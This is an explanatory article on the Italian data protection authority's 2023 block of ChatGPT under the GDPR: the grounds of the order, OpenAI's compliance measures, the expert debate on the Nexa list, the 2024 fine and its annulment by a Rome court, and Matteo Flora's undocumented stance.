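# Matteo Flora on the Italian data protection authority's 2023 block of ChatGPT

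## What did the Garante order, and how did ChatGPT return to Italy?

Matteo Flora is an Italian entrepreneur, lecturer and host of the technology policy programme "Ciao, Internet!". He also presented a programme on privacy with Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed its chatbot ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it on 28 April, after four weeks of talks and several changes.

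The Garante based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data across the European Union. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, and "processing" covers almost anything a company does with them, including collecting, storing and deleting. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the Union when they offer services to people inside the Union. A company with a European base normally answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no recognised base in March 2023, so each national authority could act for its own territory. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary only in February 2024, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which found the Garante's later fine unlawful for that reason.

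### The leak and the order

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could go to the next user on the same connection. A change OpenAI made that morning had sharply increased the number of cancellations. The fault may also have exposed the names, email and payment addresses, and partial credit card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had written to 440 people in Italy.

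The Garante read about the leak in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the decision that closed the case. The March 2023 order objected to how OpenAI handled personal data in general. Its full text, which Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* gives in two English machine translations, mentions media coverage of how ChatGPT worked but not the leak.

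The Garante imposed a provisional limitation of processing, a temporary order to stop using certain data during an investigation (Article 58 of the GDPR). It had already issued an interim order against another chatbot, Replika, in February.

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, signed the order alone. The authority's internal rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the four-member board to meet, but the measure lapses retroactively unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. The board ratified it on 8 April. On the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre in Turin, the lawyer Carlo Blengino pointed out that the order gives no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the order does not explain why the board could not have met first. The closest it comes is a passage on children receiving unsuitable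 answers.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had twenty days to report what it had done and to answer the alleged violations. Citing the Garante's announcement, Paganini (2023) reported in *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* that the maximum fine was 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the GDPR, the higher figure applies. Disobeying the order was also a criminal offence under the Italian privacy code.

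### The four grounds

Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings and five GDPR articles (5, 6, 8, 13 and 25). The order cites the articles together, but the Garante's later charges show which article applies to which finding.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from people to tell them what it will do with the data. The Garante found that OpenAI had informed neither its users nor the other people whose data it had collected. This finding was too strong about users, since OpenAI had a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March. But the policy existed only in English, new users could not easily read it before typing in their details, and it covered only data from users. People whose names appeared on web pages in the training data, the text a language model learns from, got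 no notice.

**No legal basis for training (Article 6).** Every use of personal data needs at least one of six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company process data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The Garante found no suitable basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT's algorithms. This finding had the widest reach because it concerned many people besides ChatGPT's users. OpenAI later told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

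In its defence, OpenAI said that it and its lawyers had begun documenting a legitimate interest on 11 January 2023 and had finished a first draft on 24 February. Both dates fall after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and the training took place before the launch. OpenAI replied that the GDPR did not apply to it before the launch because it had not yet offered anything to people in the Union.

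**Inaccurate output (Article 5).** Personal data must be accurate, and companies must take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. ChatGPT generates answers by predicting likely next words, so it can produce fluent but false statements about real people. OpenAI pointed out that a pop-up window warned users of possible errors, but this helps the user more than the person described. Some Italians objected that search engines return errors too. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini replied on 5 April, in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, that a search engine's users can weigh the sources and its operator can isolate and correct an entry, while ChatGPT's sources disappear during training.

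**No age check (Articles 8 and 25).** OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, but OpenAI did not check ages at registration. Article 8 concerns children's consent to online services, and Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into the design of their services. OpenAI later argued that Article 8 applies only where consent is the legal basis, and that it had not relied on consent. The wording of Article 8 supports that reading, but Article 25 applies whatever the legal basis.

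The order covered the data of everyone in Italy. The Garante based this scope on the violations taken together and on the lack of an age check, without which OpenAI could not tell children from adults.

### A limit on data and a closed website

The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not order the company to take ChatGPT offline, but OpenAI complied by shutting off access. L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* reported that the service disappeared overnight, and Orlando and Imbruglia (2023), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, date the closure to 1 April. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quotes a Twitter post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. The Garante is independent of the government. OpenAI refunded Italians who had bought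 a subscription in March and told its customers it believed ChatGPT complied with the GDPR.

Azzollini thought the distinction mattered a good deal. In her view, OpenAI could have kept the service running and left out the data the Garante had named, and since it did not, it was probably unable to separate that data from the rest. She added that a company that cannot isolate the data of a whole country presumably cannot isolate the data of one person who asks for a correction or deletion, and the GDPR requires that it be able to.

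The closure is weak evidence for this. ChatGPT needs an account and processes whatever the user types, so OpenAI could hardly have served anyone in Italy without processing that person's data. It would have had to close the service even if its training data had been perfectly separable. Azzollini's argument is stronger for people who never used ChatGPT. The order also covered people whose data were "used by the service", and blocking Italian visitors did not remove text about Italians from the model, which people in other countries kept using.

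### The talks and the nine conditions

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April. The next day the Garante sent it a list of questions about ChatGPT's workings, the information given to users, the protection of under-13s and the leak. On 5 April the board and OpenAI's top managers talked by video. OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 6 and 7 April, promising to cooperate and asking it to revoke the order.

In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, the Garante set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order, rather than revoke it, once OpenAI had met the first seven, which it had to do by 30 April. The investigation continued, and the Garante kept the right to intervene again if the changes proved inadequate. The Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) explains that the urgency would be gone once those measures were in place.

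The table lists each condition and what OpenAI had done about it when it reopened the service, according to its 28 April letter to the Garante.

| | Condition | Deadline | Position on 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining training to users and non-users | 30 April | Done |
| 2 | Let people, including non-users, object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Online form for people in Europe |
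| 3 | Let people correct false output about themselves or, if that is impossible, have their data erased | 30 April | Erasure only |
| 4 | Show users the notice before they register, and on their first return | 30 April | Done |
| 5 | Stop citing the contract as the basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| 6 | Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Online form |
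| 7 | Add an age gate | 30 April | Declared age or date of birth |
| 8 | Submit a plan for age verification | 31 May, with a start by 30 September | Deferred |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Deferred |

Orlando and Imbruglia suggest that the last two conditions stood apart simply because they would take longer.

The fifth condition needs some explanation. In its letter of 6 April, OpenAI had cited both legitimate interest and its contract with users, in terms the Garante later called confused. A contract justifies only the processing a company needs to deliver what the customer asked for, and OpenAI can answer a question without training a future model on it. European authorities had recently made the same distinction in another case. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined WhatsApp 5.5 million euros for relying on its contract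 with users to justify, among other things, processing for "service improvement".

The condition applied only to users' data. For the much larger amount of text from the web, the Garante required a notice and a right to object, and left the question of legal basis for the investigation to decide. So ChatGPT returned to Italy before anyone had settled the most far-reaching of the four grounds.

OpenAI said that it could not, for the time being, correct errors in what ChatGPT produced about people, so it offered to delete the information instead, as the third condition allowed. People who did not use ChatGPT gained the most from the changes, because they had no way to keep their data out of training until the Garante intervened. By OpenAI's account, users had been able to keep their conversations out of training since the launch, at first by writing to customer support and from February 2023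 through a form.

OpenAI reopened the service two days before the deadline. A spokesperson quoted in ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) said the company had "met or clarified" the issues. The Garante welcomed the steps forward and said it would continue its inquiry, now also within a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

The ninth condition was the first of the deferred conditions to fall due. On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had met this condition through a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, advertisements in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and a page on its website. It also proposed making an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had agreed none of this with it beforehand.

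### Age gates and age verification

From 28 April, OpenAI used an age gate in Italy that admitted or refused users according to the age they declared. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing users had to press a button to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent. A ten-year-old who entered an earlier year of birth would get through. The gate was also looser than the one the Garante had described on 11 April, which was to exclude everyone who declared an age under 18, whereas OpenAI admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent. The Garante still expressed satisfaction.

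The eighth condition called for age verification, which relies on something besides the user's word. On 31 May OpenAI proposed several methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and checks by an outside company. In September it chose the company Yoti. Users could show an identity document or take a selfie, from which Yoti's software would estimate their age with an absolute error of 1.79 years, and OpenAI would receive only the result. An error of that size leaves doubt about a child of 12 or 13, but the check is much harder to cheat than a date-of-birth field.

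### What an objection can reach

The right to object lets a person oppose certain uses of their data, including uses based on legitimate interest. In April 2023, OpenAI offered forms that let people in Europe use this right to oppose training on their data, but the objections applied almost entirely to future training.

During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word of a text well. What the model learns from any one page is spread across those numbers and mixed with the effects of everything else, so there is no entry under a person's name for OpenAI to delete. OpenAI itself told the Garante at a hearing in April 2024 that the model behind ChatGPT does not rely on a database. It said that when someone asks for erasure, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of the training of future models. Neither step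 changes what the existing model has learned. The sure way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a system of this size.

OpenAI argued at the same hearing that personal data lose their material form once software has split the text into tokens, the small units that a language model processes as numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the filter, which would be unnecessary if the model could no longer produce the information. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, were already in use when the new forms appeared. An Italian who objected on 28 April could keep their data out of later training, but could not remove what those two models had already learned about them.

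## How did Matteo Flora react, and where did he stand in the Italian debate?

Flora's reaction to the order is not known. No known text or transcript from March to May 2023 shows him commenting on the training data, the age checks, the urgency or OpenAI's decision to close the service. He probably did comment, since "Ciao, Internet!" is a video programme about this kind of news and comes out often. Audible (2026) lists an episode numbered 1553 in May 2026. But without a recording nobody can say which side he took, and his professional ties do not settle it.

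### Flora's public work

In January 2021 Flora signed a message to the Nexa mailing list as an adjunct professor of corporate reputation and storytelling at the University of Pavia, founder and co-chief executive of The Fool, co-founder of LT42, and partner in 42 Law Firm. The Fool advises businesses on their reputation, LT42 automates legal work, and 42 Law Firm specialises in digital business.

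A later biography by Trieste Next, a science festival, also lists courses on generative AI and on AI safety, and a television programme on the news channel TgCom24. It describes "Ciao, Internet!" as the first Italian podcast on technology policy. The 2021 signature doesn't list any teaching on AI, so he may have started teaching those courses after the order.

As an adviser on reputation, Flora had reason to worry about a chatbot that invents facts about people, but also about a regulator that acts without warning, since he was a partner in a law firm for digital companies.

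### Garantismi and the question of independence

Flora had written to the Nexa list to advertise Garantismi, his new video programme and podcast with Guido Scorza. The name plays on the Garante and on *garantismo*, the Italian word for insisting on legal safeguards against those in power. They planned to discuss digital rights, technology and privacy every Monday at 6 p.m. The first episode, on 11 January, was about the outward-facing cameras on Teslas and other new cars. The second covered WhatsApp, the alarmed messages then circulating about its privacy terms, and what the Garante had said on the matter.

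From its second week, then, the programme discussed the Garante's positions with one of its board members. That gave Flora regular access to an insider, but also a reason to stay on good terms with a body that a technology commentator has to judge. Scorza could explain the Garante's work without facing a hostile interviewer. But Flora advertised the connection openly, and the GDPR makes informing the public one of a data protection authority's tasks. The partnership is a reason to read Flora's comments on the Garante with some care, but it is not evidence that he supported this order. Stanzione, not Scorza, signed the order, and the board on which Scorza sat ratified it nine days later.

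The programme was still running two years after the block. The *Videointerviste* page of Guido Scorza's website lists episodes 126 and 127 next to items from spring 2025. That episode count works out to well under one a week, so there may have been no episode in the days right after the order.

In July 2025 a pseudonymous dossier titled *Garantismi o personalismi?*, which echoes the programme's name, circulated among Italian privacy specialists. It criticised Scorza's conduct in office and has no bearing on what Flora said in 2023. Its author wrote as the ghost of Stefano Rodotà, the jurist who was the Garante's first president. The lawyer Simone Aliprandi quotes Scorza's reply in Aliprandi (2025), *Stefano Rodotà (appositamente richiamato dall'Aldilà mentre giocava a scacchi)*, a discussion on the Nexa list. Scorza said that he had chosen not to comment in public, that he believed some passages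 defamed him, and that the author had disturbed the memory of a man he owed a great deal. In November, after press investigations into the Garante, Aliprandi asked Scorza whether he still thought the dossier defamatory and whether he had reported it to the courts.

### Was the order formally correct?

Much of the legal argument in the first days took place on the Nexa list, in a thread called *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023). Flora wrote none of the messages discussed here.

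Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, wrote on 1 April that the order was formally beyond reproach, and invited the privacy lawyers on the list to disagree. In his view the two main complaints were the missing notice and the missing age check. He expected that OpenAI could fix both in well under six months, the length of the pause in AI development that an open letter had just demanded. OpenAI published a notice and added an age gate within four weeks. But Nardelli did not count the legal basis for training among the main complaints, and a notice cannot provide one.

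He also rejected comparisons with authoritarian regimes, arguing that the board dated from Mario Draghi's government, not the one then in office. The date is wrong, since Scorza joined the board in 2020 and Draghi became prime minister in February 2021. But his argument still holds, because the government of 2023 had not chosen the board.

Carlo Blengino answered the next day. His complaint that the urgency was unexplained was a formal one, and it counts against Nardelli because urgency was the president's only ground for acting alone. The board's later vote did not explain the urgency either.

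Other members of the list tried to supply a justification for the order. Antonio (2023), who signed with his first name only, pointed to the Garante's press release, which mentioned the leak of 20 March, and thought this was probably the reason. The leak may well have moved the Garante to act, but it is a weak justification because the order never mentions it and does not cite Article 32, the GDPR's main rule on security. Stopping OpenAI from using Italians' data to train its models would also do little about a fault in the software that fetched stored conversations.

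Borghi (2023), a law professor at the University of Turin and co-director of Nexa, argued that two violations were together serious enough to justify an urgent measure. OpenAI was processing the data of millions of people without a legal basis, and ChatGPT was systematically producing false information about them. That is a good argument for an interim order, but not for skipping the board, since both problems were as old as ChatGPT.

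The speed of the ChatGPT block still bothered Aliprandi in 2025, when he complained that the Garante had imposed it within two days but waited years to act against Phica.net, a forum where men shared images of women without their consent. The order actually came ten days after the leak, but that hardly weakens the comparison.

### What did OpenAI have to stop?

Blengino's second objection was that nobody could tell how to comply with the order, because it did not specify which data OpenAI had to stop using or in which operations. He looked for guidance in Recital 67, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble. Under this recital, a company with automated systems should use technical means to prevent further processing of, or changes to, the restricted data, and the system should clearly indicate the restriction.

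Blengino then tried to apply this to a language model. If the training data included the archives of the big American newspapers, OpenAI would have to find, mark and lock every passage in them about a person living in Italy, whatever that person's nationality. He did not see how anyone could do this, and suspected that the order, taken literally, required OpenAI to switch off the whole model. He would first have advised OpenAI to close access from Italy, and he feared this was its only option short of closing the service worldwide.

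The recital does not quite fit the Garante's order, because it explains a person's right to have a company freeze particular records, for example while they dispute the records' accuracy. The Garante used a separate power in Article 58, which lets an authority limit or ban processing altogether and does not depend on marking records one by one. Italian lawyers can easily confuse the two, because the Italian text of the GDPR uses *limitazione* for both. The company still has to know which data concern people in Italy, however, so the practical difficulty remains.

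Azzollini saw the same difficulty, but in her view a company that could not separate Italians' data was probably failing to meet the GDPR's requirements, while Blengino faulted the authority for ordering the impossible. Both can be right, since a company can build a system that makes people's rights hard to honour, and an authority can respond with an order too vague to improve matters. The Garante seems to have recognised the problem by 11 April, when it replaced the general ban with specific measures that OpenAI could carry out, none of which required removing Italians' data from the existing model.

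### Did both sides overreact?

Guido Vetere, another member of the list, did not dispute the Garante's view of OpenAI's safeguards, but he thought both sides had dramatised the matter. He argued that the Garante could have started by asking for clarification and warning the public, and that OpenAI could have waited until the deadline expired before closing anything.

He was wrong about OpenAI because, as Blengino pointed out, the order applied immediately. Giulio De Petra, who defended the Garante in the same thread, made a similar mistake when he described the order as mild and said it gave OpenAI twenty days to say what it planned to do.

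Vetere's criticism of the Garante is harder to dismiss. The Garante sent OpenAI its questions about ChatGPT only after ordering it to stop. If it had asked first, it would have known that OpenAI already had a privacy policy for its users, and it might have written an order the company could follow. The argument against waiting is that a request for information puts no pressure on a company to change, whereas after the order OpenAI offered to meet within days.

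Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini also called the order disproportionate in an Instagram post that weekend, arguing that privacy problems affect practically all online services. That may be a reason to investigate more companies, but it does not show that the order against OpenAI went too far.

Some commentators suspected OpenAI's motives for closing ChatGPT in Italy, but they had little evidence. Blengino thought the company had probably chosen to close access to exploit the order's oddity and make a public case of it. Roberto Dolci, who worked for a technology company, expected the thousands of Italians who hoped to earn money with ChatGPT to press the Garante to soften its terms. Blengino and the sociologist Antonio Casilli compared the closure to an episode in the 1980s, when Silvio Berlusconi's television channels went dark after magistrates acted against them and the public outcry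 helped him get the law changed. But Blengino had also said that closing access was the only practical way to comply. If so, compliance alone could explain the closure, and OpenAI's quick offer to negotiate suggests it did not want a long fight.

The closure was easy to get around. Vetere wrote his message while using ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Another member of the Nexa list said a friend with no technical training had done the same as soon as the service closed. These users were still in Italy, so OpenAI was still processing the data of people the order covered, but it could not tell who they were.

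### The false death of Stefano Quintarelli

Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian entrepreneur and former member of parliament, was on the list and had himself been affected by the kind of inaccurate data in dispute. Walter Vannini, who hosts a podcast on privacy, had asked ChatGPT who Quintarelli was and received a biography with errors. After Vannini replied several times that the information was wrong, ChatGPT produced an apology and then a statement that Quintarelli had died.

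Quintarelli (2023) said the news was exaggerated and asked whether he could require the company to correct it. Dolci replied that there was no database entry to correct. He thought that, at most, an employee could step in to keep ChatGPT from repeating the mistake.

Quintarelli was not satisfied. He wrote that ChatGPT kept making wrong statements about him, and that how it produced them was not his concern. He thought information should count as personal data whether it is stored intact in a database record or compressed with some loss and spread across a matrix of numbers. Since OpenAI could evidently correct ChatGPT's output, he also thought the law should help determine when it did so.

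Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, thought the Garante was using the wrong law. He wrote that ChatGPT used no personal data except what people gave when they registered, which did not enter the model. In his view, anyone who spread a false answer as true was responsible for it, and the victim could sue for defamation or ask for a correction. In another message he added that if merely recirculating data from the web broke the GDPR, search engines would be illegal too, and that it was too early to block a technology that did no harm.

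His factual claim was mistaken, since OpenAI trained its models on web pages about people and on users' conversations. The remedy he proposed would not have helped Quintarelli much either. Under the Italian criminal code, defamation means damaging someone's reputation in front of more than one other person. A false report of someone's death is a nuisance, and could be a serious one if a bank or an employer believed it, but it is not an insult, and ChatGPT had told only Vannini. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate whether or not an error is insulting or reaches other people.

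Vetere raised a subtler doubt, asking whether a false statement violates anyone's privacy if it comes from a source that carries a warning that it sometimes makes things up. He suggested satirical websites as a comparison. But readers of satire expect every item to be invented, whereas OpenAI warned only that ChatGPT might occasionally be wrong, leaving readers to guess which sentences to disbelieve. Vetere thought OpenAI should warn people much more plainly.

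The changes of 28 April would have let Quintarelli ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from reporting his death, but not to make it describe him accurately, which he also wanted.

### Could OpenAI rely on legitimate interest?

Borghi also argued that because ChatGPT systematically produced false information about people, OpenAI could not possibly rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for processing their data. Stefano Zacchiroli, who stressed that he was no lawyer, asked why falsehoods should concern a data protection authority, and whether the Garante could close a website he had filled with nonsense about living people. Borghi replied that the Garante could step in if producing the nonsense required processing the data of millions of unsuspecting citizens.

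That reply explains why the Garante had power over ChatGPT, but the power comes from the collection of data and would exist even if every answer were true. The reply does not show that false output excludes legitimate interest. Frequent false statements about people do count heavily against the company when an authority balances those people's rights against the company's interest, but how heavily depends on how often the statements occur, how much harm they do and what the company does to prevent them. "Categorically" is therefore too strong.

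The Garante did not accept such a strict rule, since its decision of 11 April allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' data. Borghi's argument applies most strongly to people who had never used ChatGPT and appeared in its training data only because someone had written about them. The Garante had not yet taken a position on their data.

### Would better age checks need more data?

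The lawyer Lucio Scudiero saw a paradox in the demand for age checks. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, an article in the newspaper *Il Foglio*, Scudiero (2023) recalled that the Garante had imposed a similar block on TikTok in early 2021. It lifted that block after TikTok promised stronger checks, and announced that the company would consider using artificial intelligence to identify children under 13. Scudiero wrote that the company would have to monitor its users' behavior, build a statistical model of how children behave, and automatically compare each user with it. To protect children's data, it would have to collect more data about everyone, and it would sometimes misjudge a user's age.

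This is a fair account of checks based on behaviour, but Yoti's document and selfie checks did not require OpenAI to watch how people used ChatGPT. Scudiero was still partly right, because estimating age from a selfie takes artificial intelligence, and users had to show their face or an identity document to a company they might never have heard of. The April age gate avoided this problem only because it required so little of users.

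According to Audible, Flora attacked the European Commission's age-checking app as insecure in April 2026, but that was three years after the ChatGPT block and concerned a different system.

### One authority or twenty-seven?

Scudiero welcomed the order in one respect, because it reminded the public that Europe already had a law that applied to AI while politicians were still arguing over a new one. He worried that enforcement was left to 27 national authorities, each of which could follow Italy's example without consulting the others. He hoped they would not, because he thought problems that crossed borders should have cross-border solutions.

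Blengino reached a similar view by considering enforcement. He wrote that an Italian authority acting alone had no practical means of forcing an American company to obey, and that without its European counterparts it lacked even political weight. OpenAI's behaviour that month counts against his argument, since the company closed the service, negotiated and changed its product for one national authority. OpenAI had subscribers in Italy and far more in the rest of Europe, where other authorities could issue their own orders. That possibility, which worried Scudiero, may have given the Garante much of its leverage.

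## What did the episode change in Italy, and what has Flora said since?

Scudiero had worried that 27 national authorities would each act separately on ChatGPT. On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help them coordinate. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened investigations. But in March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* counted only one final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, the Garante's, which a court in Rome had just annulled.

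### The European task force

The task force published a report in May 2024 that offered only "preliminary views", because the national investigations were still running. The task force treated collecting text from the web, training on it, and answering users as separate uses of data that each need a legal basis. Unlike Borghi, it did not rule out legitimate interest as the basis for using web data. But it wanted safeguards, such as leaving out certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training, and it left OpenAI to prove that they worked.

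The report was stricter about false answers. The task force considered it useful to warn users that ChatGPT can be wrong, but said that a warning does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule and that a company cannot excuse a breach by claiming compliance is technically impossible. Quintarelli had made a similar argument when ChatGPT falsely reported his death.

These views were not binding, and a footnote mattered more in the end. Under it, authorities should hand over pending cases about continuing infringements once a company has a lead authority in the EU. OpenAI had acquired one in Ireland three months earlier.

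### The 15 million euro fine

The Garante brought formal charges against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced on 20 December that it had fined the company 15 million euros. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR. The table compares the four grounds of the 2023 order with the violations that the Tribunale di Roma lists from the 2024 decision.

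| Ground in March 2023 | Finding in November 2024 | GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| No notice to users and others | Inadequate privacy information | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 |
| No legal basis for training | No proof that OpenAI had identified a basis before it began | 5(2), 6 |
| Inaccurate output | None | |
| No age check | No system for verifying age | 24, 25(1) |
| Not in the order | Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | 33 |
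| Not in the order | Failure to run the required information campaign | 83(5)(e) |

The Garante faulted OpenAI for not showing that it had chosen a legal basis in time. It did not say that legitimate interest could never justify training on web data, so the finding is narrower than the headlines suggested. The list of violations omits inaccurate output, probably because the Garante regarded it as a continuing problem and sent it to the Irish authority. The list also omits the charge under Article 8, on children's consent. The Garante may have accepted OpenAI's argument that the article applies only to processing based on consent.

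The dispute over the campaign continued after the Garante objected on 18 May 2023. OpenAI offered messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and would hardly reach the intended public, and it refused to lend its logo.

The 2024 decision therefore ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to explain how ChatGPT collects data for training and what rights people have. According to the Garante's press release (2024), this was the first use of a power in Article 166(7) of the Italian privacy code. On the Nexa list, in the thread *GPDP*, one member thought the campaign was a much heavier and more effective sanction than the fine. That view has some merit, since OpenAI could easily afford 15 million euros and had never contacted most of the people whose data it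 had collected from the web. But OpenAI's court challenge automatically suspended the campaign, and the company never had to run it.

OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", as AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported, and said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. That comparison carries little legal weight because the GDPR sets its upper limits by worldwide turnover. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questioned the amount, noting that Clearview AI, a company criticised for mass biometric surveillance, had been fined only 5 million euros more. The article still found the underlying violations difficult to contest.

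### Why the Rome court annulled it

In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the whole amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, and did not need to rule on the other nine.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the data protection authority of the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases. On 15 February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, incorporated on 24 March 2023, as the company's European base. This was twenty days after the Garante brought its charges and more than eight months before it decided the case.

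The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by then, and it had sent only continuing matters to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a case moves to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision. The opinion says that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the judge took to mean that it could arise with finished ones too. The judge also objected that under the Garante's approach an authority would have to examine the merits to establish whether an infringement had ended, and only then would it know whether the case was its own.

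The court never decided whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls this a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That fits the outcome for OpenAI, which pays nothing, but the Garante's findings remain unrefuted. Days earlier, a Luxembourg court had annulled a 746 million euro fine on Amazon. Luxembourg's authority can reassess its case, whereas the Garante can do so only if a higher court restores its power.

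In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish base, and the conduct ended before that base existed. In their view, the judge took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it up. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes the resulting strategy for other companies, which is to launch without a European base, wait for the investigations, and set up a base before any authority reaches a decision.

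The 2019 opinion partly answers this, since it says that a transferred proceeding continues before the new lead authority. Other national authorities did send their OpenAI files to Dublin. But the opinion does not clearly settle whether Ireland may fine a company for conduct that ended before the company had any connection with Ireland. Christakis and Monga think the Court of Justice of the European Union should decide. The Garante could also appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, but no appeal is publicly known, and the ruling appears to stand.

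OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision, so the judgment does not affect the 2023 order. The judge also noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's authority leads the case. The Garante could therefore still block a company based in Dublin for up to three months, but it would have to show the urgency that Blengino could not find in the March 2023 order.

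### What can be traced to the 2023 order?

The clearest effects are the changes OpenAI made to meet the Garante's conditions for reopening ChatGPT in Italy. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the order, rather than the later fine, led to the privacy notice and the right of users to refuse the use of their data for training.

According to the same article, the European investigations also helped push OpenAI and other AI companies to set up in the Union. For OpenAI this is only partly convincing, because the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the order. The investigations may have helped turn the subsidiary into a recognised base sooner. If so, they helped establish the base that later caused the Garante to lose its case.

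The order created no new Italian rule, and no court ruled on its grounds. It gave the Garante experience with such orders, which it soon used on a larger scale than in the Replika case. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer of the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from where and on what legal basis. The companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

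The Garante questioned DeepSeek before issuing an order, as Vetere had wanted it to do with OpenAI, but it waited only two days. OpenAI negotiated and returned in four weeks, while the ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026. A temporary order works well as leverage when a company wants to stay in the market and accepts that the law applies to it, but otherwise it only excludes the company.

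Christakis and Monga also use DeepSeek as an example of what the Rome ruling could do. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because it has no base in the EU. If it acquired a recognised base a month before the first fine, each authority would lose the pending cases it had opened.

The Garante has since fined other chatbot companies. In April 2025 it fined Replika's developer 5 million euros, and Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports a fine of 158,000 euros on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Like the ChatGPT case, both cases concerned children and personal data, but neither resulted from it. The Garante had acted against Replika two months before it acted against OpenAI.

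### Law 132/2025

Italy adopted a general law on artificial intelligence, Law 132/2025, on 23 September 2025. It accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. There is no evidence that the 2023 block prompted the Italian law.

In March 2024 the Garante told Parliament and the government that it had the competence and independence to supervise AI. Parliament instead chose two bodies that, unlike the Garante, answer to the government. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the organisations that certify AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) carries out inspections and imposes penalties. Financial regulators continue to supervise their own sector.

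The law leaves the Garante's powers over personal data intact. If a new chatbot had the faults of March 2023, the Garante could still act under the GDPR, while ACN would check whether the product met the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is mainly responsible for the large models behind such products. The details were still unsettled on 14 July 2026, when the Garante adopted its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on a draft decree about the national authorities' powers under the AI Act.

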